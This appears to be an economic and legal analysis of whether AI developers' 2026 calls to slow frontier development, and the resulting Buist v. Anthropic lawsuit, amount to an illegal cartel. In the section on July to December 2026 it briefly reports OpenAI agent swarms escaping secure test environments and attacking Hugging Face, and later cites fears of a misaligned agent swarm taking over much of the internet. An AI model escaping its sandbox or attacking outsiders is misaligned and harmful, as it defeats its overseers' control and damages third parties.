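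The two factors marked present are common among competing firms, so they barely raise the probability of a cartel. The shift in market shares lowers it. Kovacic and colleagues assume, for illustration, that shares are unstable in a third of cartels and in four-fifths of other markets. On those figures, finding unstable shares would reduce a 10 per cent probability of a cartel to about 4 per cent. The real reduction is probably smaller, because shares in a market growing this fast might move a lot even if the developers were colluding.

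A single document could reverse this conclusion. If a developer's files contained a rival's unannounced price or launch date, and finding that were 150 times as likely with a cartel as without one, the probability of a cartel would rise from 4 to 87 per cent. That ratio is too high for launch dates, which often leak. With a ratio of 15, the probability would be 41 per cent. A rival's planned discount for a named customer would be stronger evidence, unless the customer had revealed it while bargaining for a better offer.

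## Testing the 2026 calls to slow AI development together

Prices and release dates give little evidence of a cartel among AI developers, but the developers' public statements about the pace of research need a separate test. On 12 September 2026 the head of Anthropic proposed that rival developers slow down together, and leading figures at three competitors replied approvingly the same day. If the companies then made an agreement, it restricted quality instead of price, as in some cartels that competition authorities have seen before.

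### Cartels that held back quality

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the country's four main carmakers and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing equipment to reduce exhaust fumes, and to install it only on dates they had set together. The carmakers had cooperated openly, presenting their work as a joint effort to solve the public problem of smog, and they shared their patents free of charge.

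Some of the best evidence came from California, where the carmakers told the state in 1964 that they could not fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. After the state approved four devices made by other companies, the carmakers found they could fit their own a year earlier. No court ruled on the allegations, because the companies settled later in 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. They admitted none of the allegations, but the decree barred them from agreeing to delay such equipment.

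The European Commission had firmer proof when it fined German carmakers in 2021. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had held regular technical meetings about AdBlue, a liquid used to clean diesel exhaust. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler revealed the cartel and paid nothing. The other two paid €875 million between them, and all three admitted taking part. The Commission had never fined companies solely for restricting technical development. It also told them that some of their cooperation was lawful, such as standardising the tanks' filler neck.

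The Phoebus cartel is the most clearly documented example. In December 1924 the world's largest light-bulb makers signed a contract that included a 1,000-hour limit on the life of a standard household bulb. Members sent samples to a laboratory in Switzerland and paid fines if their bulbs lasted too long. According to records historians later found in archives, the average life fell from about 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 in 1933–34. But the harm is open to dispute, because a longer-lasting bulb gives less light for the same electricity. Britain's Monopolies Commission accepted in 1951 that 1,000 hours was a reasonable compromise.

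In all three cases, collusion would have been hard to detect from product quality alone. The German cars met the legal limits, and a bulb that lasts 1,000 hours could have been good engineering. The useful evidence showed what each firm could have done on its own and when it could have done it.

### From July to December 2026

In July 2026, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Levine, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, 2026). They also called on governments to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*, 2026).

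The same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of AI development. He cited the attack and the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same sort of access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first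 step, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second were legally difficult.

About an hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators too. The lawsuit that followed alleges that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

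Competition continued in the following weeks, as the cheaper models released on 22 September showed. By 26 September OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. Three days later President Trump signed a voluntary accord on self-regulation with the leading AI companies.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next flagship model. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic would not begin it until at least January. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

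### The lawsuit and its missing price rise

Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after the essay. They allege that the companies broke Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is before the federal court for the Northern District of California. The subscribers live in Florida and California and want to represent paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini across the country, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

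The subscribers treat the essay as a proposal and the replies as acceptances. They also allege that company representatives had been meeting in a working group since July. According to Levine, they say in the complaint that OpenAI's global policy chief confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks.

The working group is potentially the more important allegation. A company can agree that the industry should slow down without promising to do anything, and Altman's only firm commitment on 12 September was to admit evaluators. Regular meetings would have given the companies a chance to settle details such as training schedules, but they could equally have discussed only tests and security. The minutes would therefore matter much more than the meetings themselves.

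No price went up, so the subscribers claim a quality-adjusted overcharge. They argue that a subscription buys future improvements as well as today's model, and that if developers agree to slow those improvements, the same monthly fee buys less than it would under competition.

In the earlier example of a 30 per cent slowdown, the best model after a year would score 4.2 points lower on Epoch AI's index than it otherwise would have. Demirer and colleagues found that each extra point on the index they used was associated with a price about 3.9 per cent higher. If the same relationship held here, a rough estimate is that a subscriber paying $20 a month would be overpaying by about $3 a month at the end of the year, and would have overpaid by about $18 in total. The law triples damages, which would bring the claim to about $55 per subscriber.

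That relationship came from API prices, so it could be badly wrong for subscriptions. Many subscribers might never notice a gap of four points. The estimate also attributes the whole slowdown to an agreement. If the developers would have slowed by 20 per cent for their own reasons, only the remaining 10 points would be an overcharge, and the first-year figure would fall from $18 to about $6.

Timing is another weakness, as the subscribers concede in their complaint. Models take months to develop, so an agreement made in September could not yet have affected the products on sale. Even if progress had slowed by 30 per cent the moment Amodei published his essay, the overcharge on the day of filing would have been about 5 cents a month. The subscribers reply that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models. This argument supports their request for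 an injunction, which can stop future harm, better than it supports their claim for damages.

The companies' responses were due in mid-October. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 27 October that SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that a California federal judge had refused to let the company separate itself from a suit by AI users over the leading developers' collaboration. That order was almost certainly issued in *Buist*, because the parties and the request match. It doesn't bear on whether the companies agreed to slow down. No ruling on that question had become public by early December, and the first case conference is on 23 December.

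### Did the developers slow down for their own reasons?

OpenAI's two pauses are easy to explain without collusion. A company whose agents attack outsiders risks lawsuits, lost customers and intervention by regulators, so it has good reason to stop training until it understands what went wrong. The first pause also came before Amodei's essay, although not before the alleged working group.

As with a delayed launch, an investigator could check this explanation by comparing the length of each pause with the records of repairs.

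Anthropic's delay is harder to judge because Amodei said that no safety incident had caused it. Its stated purpose was to make the next model more secure and more likely to behave as its developers intended. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. The company also fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. An investigator would want records of this work, because a company delaying only to help its rivals would have little reason to do it.

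Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, a condition that concerns Anthropic's own work. The delay would look more like part of an understanding if its length depended on whether OpenAI and Google were also waiting.

Six weeks is a real sacrifice in this market, about a third of the four months by which open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in the spring. Anthropic may have given up less than this suggests, though, because smaller research projects continued and chips held for the new model could have served paying customers.

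Economists could also test this with an event study of Anthropic's share price. If a company gives up part of its lead for no return, its shares should fall and its rivals' should rise. If investors believe that all the developers will slow down and save money, all their shares should rise. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and its shares rose by 16 per cent on 30 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

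The rise is weak evidence for or against collusion. On the same day, a broker began recommending the shares and an index provider added them to an index. Either event could have moved the price. OpenAI has no public share price for comparison, and Google's also reflects its many other businesses. Still, slower development could be profitable. UA.News cites the journalist Reed Albergotti, who argues that each new model costs far more than the last, so investors can more easily see a path to profit if the developers race less.

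### Would any of them have slowed alone?

The July letter seems to count against the companies on this question, because the signatories said that competition discouraged each of them from slowing alone. Action that is profitable only if rivals do the same is one of the plus factors courts look for. But a developer could still have its own reason to slow down, since it can bear some of the cost of its own accidents.

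In the following example, L is a developer's own expected loss from racing, including lawsuits and customers who leave after an accident. The figures are one developer's profits in billions of dollars.

| | Rival races | Rival slows |
|---|---|---|
| Developer races | 10 − L | 14 − L |
| Developer slows | 7 | 12 |

If L is 1, each developer earns more by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would earn more if they slowed down together than if they both raced. They would face the same temptation to cheat as two sellers trying to keep prices high.

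When L is 4, slowing pays whatever the rival does. OpenAI may have been in this position after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

More surprisingly, when L is 2.5, each developer earns the most by matching its rival. If the rival races, the developer earns 7.5 by racing and 7 by slowing. If the rival slows, the developer earns 11.5 by racing and 12 by slowing. Both racing and both slowing are therefore stable. To slow together, each developer only needs enough confidence that the other will slow too, and once both have slowed, neither needs the threat of punishment to keep slowing.

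The July letter fits both the first case and this one, because a developer would lose by slowing alone in either case. Altman and Brockman's November statement also fits both. According to UA.News, OpenAI wants common safety rules so that cautious companies don't lose to reckless ones.

An economist would hesitate to call the last case tacit collusion, because tacit collusion depends on fear of retaliation. A court might still find an agreement if the developers gave each other private assurances, even though each would then keep its word willingly. Customers could also lose from the slower progress. Still, the example shows that the need for reassurance is not by itself evidence that the developers want to protect their profits.

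Their commercial positions also differ. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A leader has an interest in a joint slowdown that preserves its lead, but much less interest in delaying its own model while the others continue, which is what Anthropic announced in November. The delay is therefore some evidence that Amodei's concern is sincere, but Anthropic would still gain commercially from a limit that applied to everyone.

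### What changed after September

An agreement to slow down should have changed the companies' behavior, at least once they released the models they had already trained. The public record so far is mixed.

| Developer | Signs of slowing | Signs of racing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Postponed pretraining from November to January | Released a cheaper model on 22 September |
| OpenAI | Paused training for a second time after an incident | Released cheaper models on 22 September |
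| Google | None known | Released four Gemini 4 models by 18 November |
| SpaceXAI | None known | Musk said research was unlikely to slow |

The count of Google's models comes from *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on Freedom Bunker, a partisan news site that opposes Amodei's proposals. The article also reports that Anthropic has paused new frontier releases until it can better detect misuse. Anthropic now bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping with research on future models during the new model's first 14 days, except for safety work.

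If all four companies had agreed to restrain releases, Google broke the agreement within weeks by launching new models. Its rivals should then have released their own models sooner or returned to full speed. Instead, Anthropic announced its delay 12 days after Google's last launch. That is hard to reconcile with a cartel that restrains releases and punishes cheating, but it is weaker evidence about training, because Google must have trained most of those models before September.

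There is no public sign of lower investment either. Developers had already committed to data centres years ahead, so even a serious slowdown might leave construction unchanged for a while. They could also switch chips from training new models to serving customers, which would not show up in total spending.

An agreement could cover only Anthropic and OpenAI, leaving Google free to launch as often as it liked. But Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed at different times and given different reasons, and OpenAI's main pauses followed incidents. The conduct so far therefore suggests separate decisions more than a common plan.

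Better evidence should arrive in 2027. If Anthropic finishes its security work in January and starts training while its rivals continue at their own pace, the case that the companies have an agreement will weaken. If several companies finish their safety work at different times but restart training in the same week, an investigator should ask how they chose that week.

### Would outside evaluators police a cartel?

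The Phoebus light-bulb cartel needed a laboratory to test members' bulbs because a member could profit by secretly selling longer-lasting ones. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment to pace AI development. Those evaluators could check whether developers keep their safety promises, but they could also detect cheating in a cartel.

Even a brief monthly message about whether each developer had kept to a limit could help sustain a research slowdown, as in the earlier example of a shared evaluator. If a developer's secret training run took six months, monthly inspections would cut the developer's head start from six months to one or less.

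The danger depends partly on the promise being checked. If developers promise not to train a model above a certain level until they can prevent its theft, a developer can move faster by improving its security. A limit on the number of chips used for training removes that reward. Such a limit resembles the diesel cartel, in which no manufacturer could gain by cleaning its exhaust better than the others.

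According to UA.News, Amodei considered both kinds of rule for legislation and preferred the first. Developers could still compete to meet the safety standard sooner. But if rivals wrote the standard themselves, they might set it at a level that suited the slowest of them.

Amodei's plan asks evaluators to verify safety practices and report incidents. The public needs to know if a company is breaking its promises, but a public report that covered the capabilities of unreleased models could also reveal a developer's progress to its rivals. Evaluators could publish the safety findings and give the information about capabilities only to the government.

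OpenAI's proposal has a similar weakness. It would measure a model's intelligence partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately the model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI promised to publish its results regularly. Developers calculate perplexity differently, so they can't easily compare their results yet. If they adopted a common method and reported on unreleased models, they could monitor one another's research much as the Danish concrete makers monitored one another's prices.

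Evaluators may not currently have enough access to police anything. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not fully delivered the access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Narrower access makes evaluators less useful to a cartel, but it also helps a company hide breaches of its safety commitments.

### When a slowdown protects people outside the market

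The usual economic case against collusion is based on harm to customers. It leaves out people who neither buy nor sell the product, and AI accidents could harm many of them. If developers don't pay for that harm, competition may push them to improve their models too quickly. In 1969, the economist James Buchanan similarly argued that a monopoly in a polluting industry can be less harmful than competition because it produces less.

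Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 30 per cent slowdown used earlier would cost customers an average of about 7.6 per cent of their spending in the first year, or about $8 billion based on Azhar's estimate of $110 billion in yearly spending outside China. Assuming an attack would cause $300 billion in damage, the slowdown would be worth that cost if it reduced the probability of such an attack by about 3 percentage points.

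In the second year of a slowdown, the gap in quality would be wider, and customers would lose about $23 billion even if their spending stayed the same. To justify both years, the slowdown would have to reduce the probability by nearly 11 percentage points. These figures leave out delayed medical discoveries, other benefits that don't appear in what customers pay, and any disaster worse than the one Amodei described. They are too rough to determine whether a slowdown is wise, but they show why an economist has to weigh the reduction in risk against the loss to subscribers.

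In the smog case, the carmakers' joint restraint harmed outsiders as well as customers because it held back equipment that would have protected the public. The AI proposal would hold back capabilities to give safety work time to catch up. It would lose that justification if the developers also slowed their safety research to save money, so an investigator should measure progress on capabilities and safety separately.

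Developers that arranged a slowdown themselves would also have an incentive to choose the most profitable pace, which might not be the one that best balanced progress against danger. If some developers didn't join, the slowdown might weaken competition among those that did while doing little to reduce the danger.

American courts are unlikely to settle this by asking whether a slowdown would improve welfare overall. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to consider a defence that competition itself was unreasonable. The subscribers in *Buist* similarly argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,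 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

### Who should be allowed to set the pace?

Amodei wanted the government to mediate discussions between the companies, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but thought the companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, UA.News reports.

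The subscribers who filed the antitrust lawsuit do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. American law generally protects such requests, even when rivals lobby together for a rule that would reduce competition. The complaint calls the companies' alleged agreement a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability with collective restraint, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

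Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Álvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, say that companies can already collaborate on safety without an antitrust exemption. The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and warnings about threats lawful, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). Courts would judge these under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against any harm to competition. The firm thinks a defence based on benefits would be fragile for an agreement to slow innovation, because an agreement between rivals to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law forbids.

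This division seems right, and it suggests that a waiver for safety conversations would change less than Amodei hoped. It might reassure cautious lawyers, but conversations about slowing down are the most likely to need it. Since customers can sue even when the agencies don't, only Congress could protect the companies from a case like *Buist*.

Congress has protected some cooperation before. Under a law first passed in 1984, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures. Companies that notify the government of a venture face ordinary instead of triple damages if they lose an antitrust case. A joint programme of safety tests could probably qualify. The law generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict what each member does in its own research, so it would not protect a joint limit on training.

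Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for a waiver. They must judge for themselves whether their agreement meets the conditions for an exemption, which include giving consumers a fair share of the benefits and restricting competition no more than necessary. The European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but companies cannot treat it as immunity.

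The government could set the limits instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit recursive self-improvement and the pace of frontier development. One rule would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build its successors. Developers would have to obey the law whatever their rivals did, so they would not need to exchange promises.

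Critics worry that the leading companies would write such rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that only incumbents can afford the lawyers needed to comply and that the plan trusts the regulator too much. Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies whose models are at or near the frontier, but he would let the regulator set the threshold. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture. He says capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the public is watching the AI debate closely.

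President Trump dismissed the danger from AI as a hoax, yet the accord he signed on 29 September brought the same companies together to regulate themselves. Legal 500 notes that the accord gave them no immunity. If they adopt a common safety practice, the accord may help explain why they did so at the same time, but it would not excuse a private agreement about how fast to train their next models.
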